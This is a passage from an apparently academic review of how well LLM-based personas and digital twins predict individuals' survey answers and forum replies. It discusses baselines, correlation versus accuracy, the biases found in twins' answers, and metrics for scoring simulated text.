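Results from other studies are similar, if less extreme. In Peng and colleagues' data, random answers scored 0.629, and digital twins had an accuracy of about 0.75 but an average correlation of only about 0.2. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used four recent models to simulate participants in a survey from the Covid pandemic and found accuracies mostly between 0.75 and 0.80. They also found a negative slope when they plotted each persona's error against the person's real answer,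 as happens when personas guess too high for people with low answers and too low for people with high ones.

Spreading the answers out afterwards doesn't fix this. In a separate test on personality questions, Zhang and Ma adjusted the personas' answers until their distribution resembled the human one, and the correlations across people fell. The adjustment restored the variety but added no information about where each person belongs in the distribution.

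Accuracy and correlation can also favour different models. For *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built personas of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions. The most accurate persona, at 78.8%, used Gemma 4, while the highest correlation, 0.59, came from Qwen 3. Letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation but left accuracy unchanged, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the benefit of reasoning.

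Readers also have to check whether a study calculates its correlations within each person or across people. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' high correlations are within each person, comparing that person's five trait scores, or five game choices, with the persona's. A persona can do well on this by being more generous in the games where most people are. In the November version, the correlation between demographic personas' game choices and people's own is 0.56 within each person. Across people within each game, it is 0.04 for the demographic personas, 0.11 for the interview personas, and 0.44 for people's own retest. For the personality traits, the interview personas' correlation is 0.83 within people and 0.56 across them.

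Correlation across people is the more relevant of the two for someone who wants to know what the woman thinks, because it depends on how she differs from her neighbours.

Inconsistency lowers correlations too, but there is an old correction for it that avoids the flaw in normalised accuracy. Spearman's correction divides by a square root:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{\text{people}} \times r_{\text{personas}}}}$$

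where $r_{\text{people}}$ is the correlation between people's two rounds of answers and $r_{\text{personas}}$ is the correlation between two runs of the personas. On survey questions with ordered answers, the interview personas' correlation with people was 0.57, people's retest was 0.76 and the personas' rerun was 0.99. The corrected figure is 0.66. Simply dividing 0.57 by 0.76 would have given 0.75, because it treats people's correlation with themselves as the limit. The limit for a predictor without noise is the square root of 0.76, which is 0.87.

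### A reply that happens only once

None of these corrections can be applied to an ordinary held-out reply. The woman answered a neighbour's post about the flats only once. If a researcher asked her to answer it again, she would probably remember what she had said. She would also be writing to a researcher instead of the town, so any difference might reflect the gap between her public and private views rather than inconsistency.

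Her own later posts are one substitute. People on town forums often repeat the same arguments, and she may have answered two very similar complaints a few weeks apart. How often people take the same stance on such pairs is a rough measure of their consistency. It is probably too high for people in general, because those who answer twice tend to care about the subject, and because contradicting oneself in front of the same readers is embarrassing. Differences between the two complaints lower it. A program that copies her earlier stance, without a language model, is also a useful baseline for the persona.

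Another substitute is to use other people's consistency. Researchers could show the same post to a panel, ask for each member's stance, and ask again after two weeks. This may work, because questions on which Hout and Hastings found low reliability also tended to have low consistency among Park and colleagues' participants, with a correlation of 0.68 over the 131 shared questions. Hout and Hastings' reliability estimates averaged 0.85 for religious identity and beliefs but 0.61 for confidence in leaders, so a persona should be less accurate on some subjects than others, whoever it represents. But a panel can't show how consistent this particular woman is, and people's consistency varies a good deal, with a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points among Park and colleagues' 1,052 participants.

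Posts that span several years raise the further problem of real change. With three rounds of answers it is possible to separate change from noise. Suppose that noise multiplies every correlation between rounds by the same factor $\rho$, the reliability, and that real change multiplies it by $s_{12}$ between the first and second rounds and by $s_{23}$ between the second and third. Then $r_{12} = \rho s_{12}$, $r_{23} = \rho s_{23}$ and $r_{13} = \rho s_{12} s_{23}$, so

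$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

If answers from neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.72 and those from the first and third at 0.648, the reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.8. The same calculation could use three dated posts on one issue from each of several hundred people, although it would give the reliability for the group, not for any one author.

Any such figure also applies only to the aspect of the reply that the researcher compares. If the thread came up again, the woman would probably still oppose building on the wood, but she might give a different reason first and would almost certainly use different words. A persona that gets her stance wrong has therefore probably done worse than she would, but not necessarily if it only misses her wording.

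Without a retest or a substitute for one, a raw score for a single persona is hard to interpret, but two predictors can still be compared on the same held-out replies. Noise in those replies lowers both scores and narrows the gap between them, but the predictor that better estimates what each person is likely to say still scores higher on average.

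## Whether a persona beats population averages and demographic descriptions

A persona's score means little until researchers have run a suitable *baseline*, a simple predictor, on the same questions. Suppose that 70% of the people on the woman's town forum oppose building flats on the wood. A program that answers "oppose" for everybody scores 70% without using any posts, so a persona that also matches 70% of people's answers may contain a great deal of information about them or none.

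### Six baselines

The table lists the main ones, roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

| Baseline | How it produces an answer for the woman | What a persona shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Picks an option by lot | Its answers are better than noise |
| The model with no information about the person | Puts the question to the same model and adds nothing about her | Information about her improved the answer in some way |
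| The population's most common answer | Gives whatever most people in the town say | It distinguishes between people |
| A demographic persona | Gives the model her age, sex, education and so on | Her history adds something that a form would miss |
| Another person's history | Gives the model a different forum member's posts | The benefit comes from her posts in particular |
| A simple statistical model trained on the same data | Applies patterns in other people's answers to her earlier answers | The language model adds something that ordinary statistics can't extract |

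The order is only approximate. If nine people in ten oppose the flats, guessing "oppose" for everyone is right 90% of the time, and few personas will do better. No single answer matches more people than the most common one, so a persona that beats it must reflect differences between people. On rating scales, researchers usually use the average answer instead.

Two of the baselines, the town's most common answer and a statistical model, need responses to the new question, which may not exist when the council announces its decision. A regression, for example, could use 300 residents who had answered both the new question and ten old ones about planning. It would estimate how much weight to give each old answer, then apply those weights to the woman's ten answers. Researchers can run both baselines later to judge a persona, but a council that wants a forecast on the first day can't. A persona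 that predicts less accurately than the most common answer may still be useful when nobody knows that answer, though mainly as a guess about the town.

### Person-specific gain and the swap control

*Person-specific gain* is how much better a persona does with the target person's own history than without it or with someone else's. If $S$ is the score on a fixed set of questions, there are two versions:

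$$G_{\text{none}} = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{none}} \qquad\qquad G_{\text{swap}} = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{other}}$$

The second version requires a *swap control*, in which researchers give the model another person's history and check whether its score falls. Suppose the model scores 60 with no history, 66 with a stranger's posts and 70 with the woman's own. A stranger's posts would then have provided six of the ten points the model gains from hers. Any member's posts show how people on the forum talk and which side most of them take, and they may also make the model sound less like a balanced, helpful assistant.

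The two versions can also differ in the other direction. If the scores are 60 with no posts, 50 with a stranger's posts and 61 with her own, the swap gain is 11 points. The model is clearly using the posts, since a stranger's lower the score by 10 points, but her own raise it by only 1. Reporting only the swap gain would make this persona look far better than it is, so it's safer to report both versions.

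How hard the test is depends on whose posts replace the woman's. It is easy if the stranger is a man who wants nothing built anywhere. If the researchers instead choose another member who favours new homes and defends the woodland, and the score doesn't fall, the persona has captured a type of person that includes her. That might satisfy a pollster, but not anyone who wants to know what she, rather than her ally, would say about this site.

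### Demographic personas can be worse than the average

A demographic persona can be a weaker baseline than the population's average answer, even though it uses more information. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, had three leading models answer for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The questions came from ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to politics. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than the models' group-specific answers. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely showed correctly which groups differed most.

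Ratto's finding weakens any result that shows only that a method beats a demographic persona, such as Li and Conrad's result for SPIRIT. The two findings don't conflict, since Ratto's is about groups and Li and Conrad's is about individuals, but the national average might also have beaten the baseline that SPIRIT beat.

Pew Research Center also reported in September 2026 that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Pew describes its synthetic respondents as digital twins and gave the models profile information about them, so they were not necessarily bare demographic personas. They still had the faults that critics associate with such personas. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), another part of the same study, reports that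 they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

A set of personas can be as accurate as possible about individuals and still show both faults. Suppose that 60% of the town's renters support the flats, as do 40% of its homeowners. With no other information, the best guess is "support" for any renter and "oppose" for any homeowner. A model that always makes the best guess is right about 60% of individuals, which is as good as the information allows. But all of its renters then support the flats and all of its homeowners oppose them, so the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100. Having each persona answer "support" with the probability found in its group would correct the group totals, but it would lower the share of individuals the model gets right to 52%.

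Verasight, a polling firm with a commercial interest in the answer, gives an example close to the woman's own subject in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* It asked whether people would rather limit local zoning rules to build more homes or leave the rules unchanged. The demographic personas put the wrong option in the lead, exaggerated support for both and produced almost no "don't know" answers. They were better at inferring the direction of national partisan opinion, but even on presidential approval, the model misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Donald Trump as approving of him.

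### The Twin-2K-500 study

Peng and colleagues tested whether a much fuller record of each person would do better, in a paper that appeared in 2025 and later in *Science Advances*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of just over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions over four sittings totaling about 145 minutes. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. Most of the others measured cognitive ability, economic preferences and susceptibility to well-known biases, or asked about buying products at various prices.

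The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, likelihood of applying for a job and attitudes to hiring by algorithm. Each person's digital twin answered the same questions. The twin was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, prompted with the person's entire record of about 128,000 characters. Peng and colleagues had fixed the outcomes and the basic measures of performance in advance. Many of the questions were new, which reduced the risk that the results were already in the model's training data.

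The twins were compared with random answers, the same model given no information about the person, and personas based on only 14 demographic facts.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

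With no information about the person, GPT-4.1 achieved 88% of the improvement over random answers that it achieved with the full record. The full record's lead of 0.014 over no information was statistically significant, but its lead of 0.002 over demographics was not. The demographics were unusually informative, though, because they included political party, ideology, religion and religious attendance, which on some questions revealed much of what the person believed.

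The correlations are more favourable to the twins. A correlation across people acts as a kind of swap control, because randomly shuffling the records among participants would remove almost everything the records contribute to it. The correlation wouldn't fall quite to zero, because participants in some of the studies saw different versions of a question, and those differences alone gave a model with no information about the participants a correlation of 0.080. The gain from the person's own record is therefore about 0.12, of which 14 demographic facts provide 0.065 and the other 500 or so answers 0.052.

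### Why the correlation rose and the accuracy didn't

The full record helped the twins to put people in the right order, but at low correlations even a real improvement in the order removes very little error. Suppose the personas' average answer to a question is right. If people's answers have standard deviation $\sigma$, the personas' answers have standard deviation $k\sigma$, and the correlation between them is $r$, the mean squared error is

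$$\sigma^2\,(1 + k^2 - 2kr)$$

Giving everyone the average answer means $k = 0$ and an error of $\sigma^2$. The personas improve on this only if $k$ is less than $2r$. With a correlation of 0.2, personas whose answers vary more than 40% as much as people's do are less accurate than the average answer, even though they contain information about how people's views differ.

The error is lowest when $k = r$, where it equals $\sigma^2(1 - r^2)$. A correlation of 0.145 can therefore reduce the squared error by at most 2.1%, and a correlation of 0.197 by at most 3.9%. The full record nearly doubles the possible reduction, but even the larger reduction is too small to show up in the accuracy. Peng and colleagues measured absolute error, so these percentages don't apply exactly to their scores.

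The contrast was sharpest for how strongly participants felt a lack of control. The full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The full record is therefore much more useful for identifying which participants feel the least control than for estimating how much control a particular participant feels.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues described five patterns in the twins' errors. One was that the twins' answers varied less than people's, on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Another was that they stayed close to the model's default, the answer it gave with no information about the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed from that default by 0.175 on average, but from the person's own answer by 0.252.

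The second distortion is stereotyping. The twins were closer still to the demographic personas, at a distance of 0.132. Although the model had more than 500 answers about each person, its output resembled what it would have produced from 14 answers.

The twins were also more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. If the twins mostly gave typical answers, they would be more accurate for moderates, whose answers are close to typical. Personas built from political posts may be less accurate, because Törnberg found that the people who post most about politics tend to be the most polarised.

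The twins' answers were also ideologically distorted. Compared with the answers of their human counterparts, they expressed a stronger belief that people are fair and can be trusted, more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If many of the errors run in the same direction, averaging over more twins won't remove them.

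Finally, the twins were too knowledgeable and too rational. They tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, unlike the participants. In a new experiment, they also failed to reproduce people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. They reproduced it strongly in a famous older experiment, probably because the published result was in the training data. Testing personas only on famous experiments would therefore make them look much more faithful than they are.

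### Demographics against what someone has already said

The questionnaire answers in Twin-2K-500, which include 279 personality ratings, are unlike what most people post online. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used votes from the website Debate.org, which are closer to posts. Members voted for one side in debates on topics from euthanasia to chess. Malone and colleagues turned the votes of 5,775 members into statements such as "I disagree with the following: There is a god." They gave nine small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the oldest 80% of each member's statements, about 16 on average, and had each model predict the rest.

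The researchers removed any earlier statement that was too similar in meaning to one the model had to predict. This prevents the model from copying an answer, but it makes the test harder than many real uses. For example, the woman's persona could draw on dozens of posts that say almost exactly what she thinks about new homes.

The score is macro F1. For each answer, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's "agree" predictions that were right, say) and recall $R$ (the share of real agreements that the model found):

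$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "agree" and "disagree", multiplied here by 100. Guessing gives a score of roughly 50. The table shows the nine models' average macro F1 for some of the 23 topics.

| Topic | No information | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
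| Science | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Technology | 47.1 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| All 23 topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

Averaged over all topics, earlier stances helped hardly more than demographics, and using both was only slightly better than using either alone. In sport and technology, demographics helped little and earlier stances helped more, while in politics and religion, demographics helped at least as much as earlier stances. Malone and colleagues suggest this is because political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity.

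Another, simpler explanation is that the demographic information included the member's political and religious ideology. A model predicting whether someone believes in God might already have the word "Agnostic" in its prompt, which is effectively the person's stance on the question. With only age, sex, education and income, demographics would probably have done worse on the two topics where they did best.

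Macro F1 is a poor guide to whether these models beat always guessing the most common answer. If a topic has equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, a program that always answers "agree" is right half the time but has a macro F1 of only 33 out of 100, because its F1 for "disagree" is zero. Macro F1 is designed to penalise such programs, so a model can beat them on this measure while answering fewer questions correctly.

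### A word count against 27 language models

Few studies include the statistical baseline, perhaps because building it takes training data and extra work. Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) included one in *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*. They surveyed 1,511 people in Serbia and recorded how each reacted to 56 real social media posts. They turned the survey answers, on topics such as age, region, politics and trust in institutions, into personas at three levels of detail, then had 27 language models use the personas to predict the reactions.

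With five possible reactions (like, dislike, comment, share or none), the personas were right 70.7% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret for the same reason as the 70% on the town forum. In a second study, Bojic and colleagues therefore limited the choice to like or dislike and used a measure that corrects for chance, the Matthews correlation coefficient. If $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of likes and dislikes that the model predicted correctly, $FP$ the dislikes it predicted as likes and $FN$ the likes it predicted as dislikes, then

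$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect. When likes and dislikes are equally common and the predictor is right about a share $a$ of each, the score is $2a - 1$.

The best language model scored 0.29, while a conventional text classifier using the same persona descriptions and posts scored 0.36. In the equal case, those scores would correspond to being right about 64.5% and 68% of the time. According to the study's website, *Can you out-predict the AI?*, the best model was GPT-5.2 and the classifier combined TF-IDF with logistic regression. TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a text and the rarer it is in other texts. Logistic regression then learns how much each word raises or lowers the chance of a like.

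According to the website, the signal was in the words and the language models had no special ability to simulate a person. The first claim is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't establish the second, because the classifier had learned from real reactions in the same survey and the language models were given no examples. The classifier could have learned that Serbian users tend to like posts containing certain words, which is knowledge about the population and this set of posts. A language model trained on the same reactions might have caught up. The result does support training a simple classifier before paying for a language model when a few thousand real reactions are available.

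The language models also beat a baseline that used only demographics, but this was expected because the baseline had no access to the posts. More detailed personas barely improved the predictions. The choice of model mattered far more, with the best 13 percentage points ahead of the worst. The models correctly predicted 67.9% of reactions to positively framed posts but only 54.8% of reactions to negatively framed ones, which limits their use for predicting objections.

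### The case for individual twins

Defenders of individual twins can argue that these studies gave the models the wrong information. Vocabulary test scores do little to predict what someone thinks of algorithmic hiring, however many the record contains. Zhang and Ma found that a person's full record predicted answers to personality questions better than demographics alone, and that a small selection of the most relevant answers did nearly as well as the full record. Kinzinger and Hartmann added answers from a German household survey in stages, starting with the most informative questions. Both accuracy and correlation rose at every stage, although the last quarter of the questions added little. Their best correlation, 0.59, was about three times that of the Columbia twins. But their test questions came from the same survey as the inputs, and answers about someone's job and family may largely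 determine other answers about their household.

The benefit can disappear when the information comes from a different part of a person's life. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write personas from people's film reviews or shopping records, then used the personas to simulate how demographic groups answer surveys. The error was the share of the simulated distribution that was in the wrong place, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the General Social Survey it was 0.169 with no information, 0.151 with a single demographic fact, 0.163 with personas from shopping and 0.169 with personas from film reviews. One reason was that the model often guessed the reviewers' demographics wrongly and so put personas in the wrong groups. Personas built from other answers to the target survey worked better, and adding more answers improved them.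 The study simulated groups, not individuals, but the pattern fits the other results. The relevance of a history seems to matter more than its length, so the woman's posts about planning should help a lot in predicting her view of the flats and hardly at all in predicting her views on vaccination.

So far, better models don't seem to have increased the advantage of using a person's own words over a demographic description. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and none beat GPT-4.1. Their highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero. Zhang and Ma tried newer open models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, and accuracy stayed between 67.8% and 72.0%, no better than the dataset's creators had reported. The strongest evidence that newer models help comes from Park and colleagues' rerun of their interview study, in which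 Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-4o. But Opus 5.5 improved the demographic personas too, so the interview's lead in normalised accuracy hardly changed. The lead was between 0.09 and 0.12 with GPT-4o, depending on which version of the demographic figure one uses, and 0.11 with Opus 5.5.

Defenders also point out that no persona can beat the average answer to a question on which nearly everyone agrees, and that an average over 164 outcomes includes many where people barely differ or answer carelessly. Carelessness can't explain most of the shortfall. Even if people's answers on two occasions correlated at only 0.6, Spearman's correction would raise the twins' correlation from 0.197 to about 0.25. The point about agreement is stronger, and the result for lack of control shows how well a twin can do when people differ and the record covers the subject. But Peng and colleagues found lower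 correlations for political outcomes than for others, even though people disagree about politics and the record included their party and ideology. Correlations were still lower where some answers were more socially acceptable, because the twins tended to give the acceptable answer.

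## How a simulated reply is scored against the real one

A simulated reply can take the same stance as the real one but give different reasons, or use similar wording but take a different stance. Each method of scoring free text measures a different aspect of the similarity.

Suppose a neighbour posts that the council has approved the flats on the wood, and the woman replies, "For God's sake, don't build on that wood. You can't replant trees that old." The table shows four replies a persona might have written instead, with their scores on two measures that count the words each shares with hers.

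| Label | Simulated reply | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Leave the woodland alone! It took centuries to grow. Nobody can bring it back. | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic | Please don't build on that site. The roads can't take the traffic we have. | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Homes | For God's sake, people need homes more than that wood. Ignore the moaners. Build! | 0.43 | 0 |
| Reversal | For God's sake, just build on that wood. You can replant trees that old. | 0.86 | 0.53 |

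The paraphrase expresses her stance and her reason in other words. The traffic reply takes the same stance for a different reason. The homes reply expresses her anger but takes the opposite stance. The reversal repeats almost all of her words but means the opposite.

### Shared words

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two replies share. If $P$ is the share of the simulated reply's words that occur in the real one, and $R$ the share of the real reply's words that occur in the simulated one, the score is $2PR/(P+R)$. All five replies have 14 words, so the score here is the number of shared words divided by 14, which is 12/14 for the reversal.

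BLEU also counts runs of two, three and four words. If $p_n$ is the share of the simulated reply's $n$-word runs that occur in the real reply,

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty for replies shorter than the real one, and equals 1 here. For the reversal, the four shares are 12/14, 9/13, 6/12 and 3/11. The homes reply shares no run of four words with the real one, so its whole score is zero.

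Both measures compare only wording. They score the reversal highest and the paraphrase lowest, which is nearly the opposite of what someone interested in her views would want. A low score is therefore hard to interpret. In Schwager and colleagues' English test, Llama 3.1 without further training had a BLEU of 0.053 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.19, but it could have received those scores while getting many people's views right or very few.

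### Embedding distance

Researchers use *embedding distance* to compare meaning instead of wording. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. If $a$ and $b$ are the lists for two replies, the distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Some studies report the fraction alone, as cosine similarity, so that higher is better.

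The paraphrase should do much better on this measure than on word counts, because "woodland" and "wood" have similar embeddings. The reversal would probably still score highest. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well three embedding models retrieve arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the model that Schwager and colleagues use to score replies, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments concerned the right claim but took the wrong side. Removing the stance words from the query hardly changed the similarities, so the model was mostly matching topics.

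This evidence is indirect, because finding arguments on request is a different task from comparing two replies. Further training on opposing arguments cut the stance error to 2%, although on another test set the trained model more often retrieved arguments that took the right side of the wrong subject. An earlier paper, *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), trained an embedding model to register negation, and the model's similarity scores correlated at 0.72 with the ratings in the paper's test set.

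In one of Schwager and colleagues' examples, a reply seems to score better because of its wording, not the view it expresses. Someone had posted that, according to NASA, July was the hottest month ever recorded on Earth, and the target person answered "LOL". Llama 3.1 wrote "By a landslide in the land of make believe", at a distance of 0.26 from the real reply. After further training on other users' replies, it wrote "LOL the Moon???", at a distance of 0.13. The person was probably laughing at the claim, in which case the first reply expresses their view, while the second is close to nonsense but repeats the "LOL".

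The measure does catch some failures. Where the real person had sympathised with a complaint about a meeting, the trained model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job", which had a distance of 0.58, while "That is annoying" had a distance of 0.22. In another case, the target person responded to the death of somebody's father by writing that they were so sorry for the loss. A simulated reply that offered condolences in different words had a distance of 0.29, slightly more than the NASA joke, though it plainly matched the person's meaning. Distances are therefore more useful for comparing two replies to the same post than as absolute grades.

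### Stance labels

Researchers measure stance directly by having people or a classifier label both replies as pro, anti or neutral, then counting how often the labels agree. If the topic is building flats on the wood, the paraphrase and the traffic reply match the woman's label, but the homes reply and the reversal don't. The measure can't distinguish the paraphrase from the traffic reply because the labels don't include reasons.

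A classifier may also confuse stance with emotional tone. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) illustrates the difference with a tweet that expresses an opinion about Jeb Bush, when the question is the tweeter's stance on Donald Trump. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020) found that people often expressed opposition in positive words, and that classifiers did better when the tone matched the stance. Such a classifier could label the homes reply "anti" because it sounds angry.

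The classifier labels both the simulated reply and the real one, so it can make an error on either. Suppose there are only two stances and the classifier labels 90% of replies correctly, with independent errors. Even a persona that always had the right stance would then be scored as matching the real replies only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

### A language model as judge

An *LLM judge* is a language model that receives the real reply and the simulated one, with instructions for scoring the match. Wu and colleagues instruct theirs to extract between one and three key points from the real reply. The judge gives each point a value $m_i$ from 0 (missed or contradicted) to 1 (perfectly reflected), then sets a penalty $P$ for unsupported, irrelevant or conflicting additions. With $K$ key points,

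$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i - P\right)$$

The woman makes two key points in her reply, that she opposes building on the wood and that trees that old are irreplaceable. A judge might give the paraphrase 1 for the first point and 0.9 for the second, which average to 0.95. The traffic reply might get 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, less a penalty of 0.3 for an argument she didn't make, leaving 0.2. The homes reply and the reversal would both get 0. This is the first of the measures to rank the replies sensibly for someone who cares about stance and reasons.

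*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 5 that also covers style. A 4 requires the same opinion and logic, with only minor differences in style. A reply gets a 2 if it fails badly on any one of opinion, logic or style, and a 1 if it contradicts the real reply. On this scale, the paraphrase would get about 4, the traffic reply 2, and the homes reply and the reversal 1. A reply with the woman's exact argument in the language of a press release would also get 2, so readers can't tell which part failed if a study reports only the average. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by also having the judge score stance, values, emotion and other aspects separately.

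### TwinVoice and picking out the real reply

Another approach is to mix the real reply with other candidates and ask the model which one the person wrote. Du and colleagues use four candidates in total, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. They also have the model write its own reply. GPT-5 then judges which of the four candidates this reply most resembles and scores it from 1 to 5.

TwinVoice covers three settings. The social one has 2,000 tasks from a Chinese microblogging site, the interpersonal one has 2,500 from Telegram messages in several languages, and the narrative one has 1,187 from characters in eight novels.

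| Setting | Picks real reply: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Picks real reply: Claude Sonnet 4 | Own reply matched to real one: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Own reply matched to real one: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge's score (1–5): GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judge's score (1–5): Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 34.9% | 53.9% | 26.0% | 37.5% | 2.57 | 2.67 |
| Interpersonal | 41.2% | 84.4% | 40.1% | 52.9% | 1.53 | 1.67 |
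| Narrative | 66.3% | 90.2% | 46.2% | 53.4% | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| Average | 47.5% | 76.2% | 37.4% | 47.9% | 2.03 | 2.12 |

GPT-5 averaged 71.2%, 48.5% and 2.13. All three models are well behind those of late 2026. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 raised the rate of picking the real reply by almost 29 points, but raised the judge's score by only 0.09. Recognising someone's reply is much easier than writing it, so a high score for picking the real reply is weak evidence that a model can write a faithful one.

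The choice of wrong answers also affects the score. In the social setting, they are other people's real replies to similar posts. Language models wrote them for the novels and, according to the paper's description of the data, for Telegram. In those two settings, a model could do well by spotting the human-written line without knowing anything about the person, which may explain some of the gap between 54% and 84% or 90%. The social tasks are also probably easier than everyday forum replies, because Du and colleagues kept only those where the user's history resembled the real reply much more than the nearest wrong answer.

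A correct choice measures different things depending on the candidates. If the woman's reply sits among three from neighbours who want the flats, the model can identify it by stance alone, but if all four replies oppose the flats, the model has to recognise her reasons or her wording. The version with a judge has a worse flaw, because it could count the reversal as a success. The reversal has nearly the same words as the woman's real reply, so a judge asked which candidate it most resembles might well choose hers.

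Du and colleagues also labelled each task with the main ability it requires. Three abilities concern content (consistent opinions, recall of personal facts and logical reasoning), and three concern expression (choice of words, tone and sentence structure). Models did best on choice of words and consistent opinions, and worst on tone and recall. On 50 social tasks, three human annotators averaged 64% correct and their majority vote scored 66%, while GPT-5 scored 60%. The majority vote was right on three more tasks than GPT-5, too few to establish that people are better.

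Ordinary text measures were even less sensitive than the judge. BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings, gave all seven models that Du and colleagues tested scores between 75.8 and 76.9.

### How far judges agree with people

In TwinVoice, the judge agreed with human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another. For choosing among four candidates, Cohen's kappa was 0.65 between judge and humans and 0.67 between humans. For scores from 1 to 5, the rank correlation was 0.59 between judge and humans and 0.61 between humans. Each comparison used only 50 items, and a correlation of about 0.6 between humans means that their scores are an imprecise standard.

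Human raters agree with a model judge more often when the difference between two simulations is large. For *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the researchers compared pairs of simulated conversations without knowing the scores given by the judge, GPT-5.4 mini. They preferred the conversation the judge had scored higher in 33 of 41 pairs where the scores differed by one point, and in 97.4% of pairs where they differed by at least three. They left out ties, which would have been the hardest cases. Agreement also depends on the task. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), kappa between a judge and one human ranged from 0.12 to 0.96 across tasks, and it was lowest where several responses were equally acceptable, as is normally the case with forum replies.

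AI judges can agree closely overall even when one of them often misses omissions. *S²-MAS* (2026) had two AI judges and six people rate 100 written profiles against the survey records behind them. The judges were within one point of each other in 94% of comparisons, but the human ratings averaged 4.57 out of 5, and agreement is easy when nearly every profile scores close to the maximum. When the researchers removed information from profiles, one judge lowered its score in all 24 cases and the other in only 2.

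*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on replies written to fit a personality trait. GPT-5.4 was 97% accurate when the wrong answer was the opposite trait. When the wrong answer was a different but not opposite trait, accuracy fell to between 45% and 47% on a strict measure that scores related examples together. A smaller model, Qwen, improved from 36.5% to 68.2% on these hard cases when it assessed a reply's goal, attitude to the listener and style separately. The test used trait descriptions instead of real individuals, but it suggests that a judge would usually catch a reply that reverses the stance of the person being simulated, and could easily miss the difference between that person and an ally who shares the stance.

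### Ratings by human readers

The best judge of a simulated reply is the person being simulated. Wu and colleagues had 111 people answer a Reddit post, then rate from 1 to 10 how similar three simulated replies were to their own. The woman would almost certainly put the paraphrase first. She might also like the traffic reply and think she could have made that point. Asking her would reveal this, while comparing the traffic reply with her single real reply would not, but asking also lets her be generous.

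A judge's scale can be arbitrary. Participants gave Wu and colleagues' best model an average of 6.5 out of 10, while the LLM judge gave it 25.6 out of 100 on replies from the same Reddit forum. The two tests used different people and different kinds of profile, but much of the gap probably comes from the judge's instructions to be strict.

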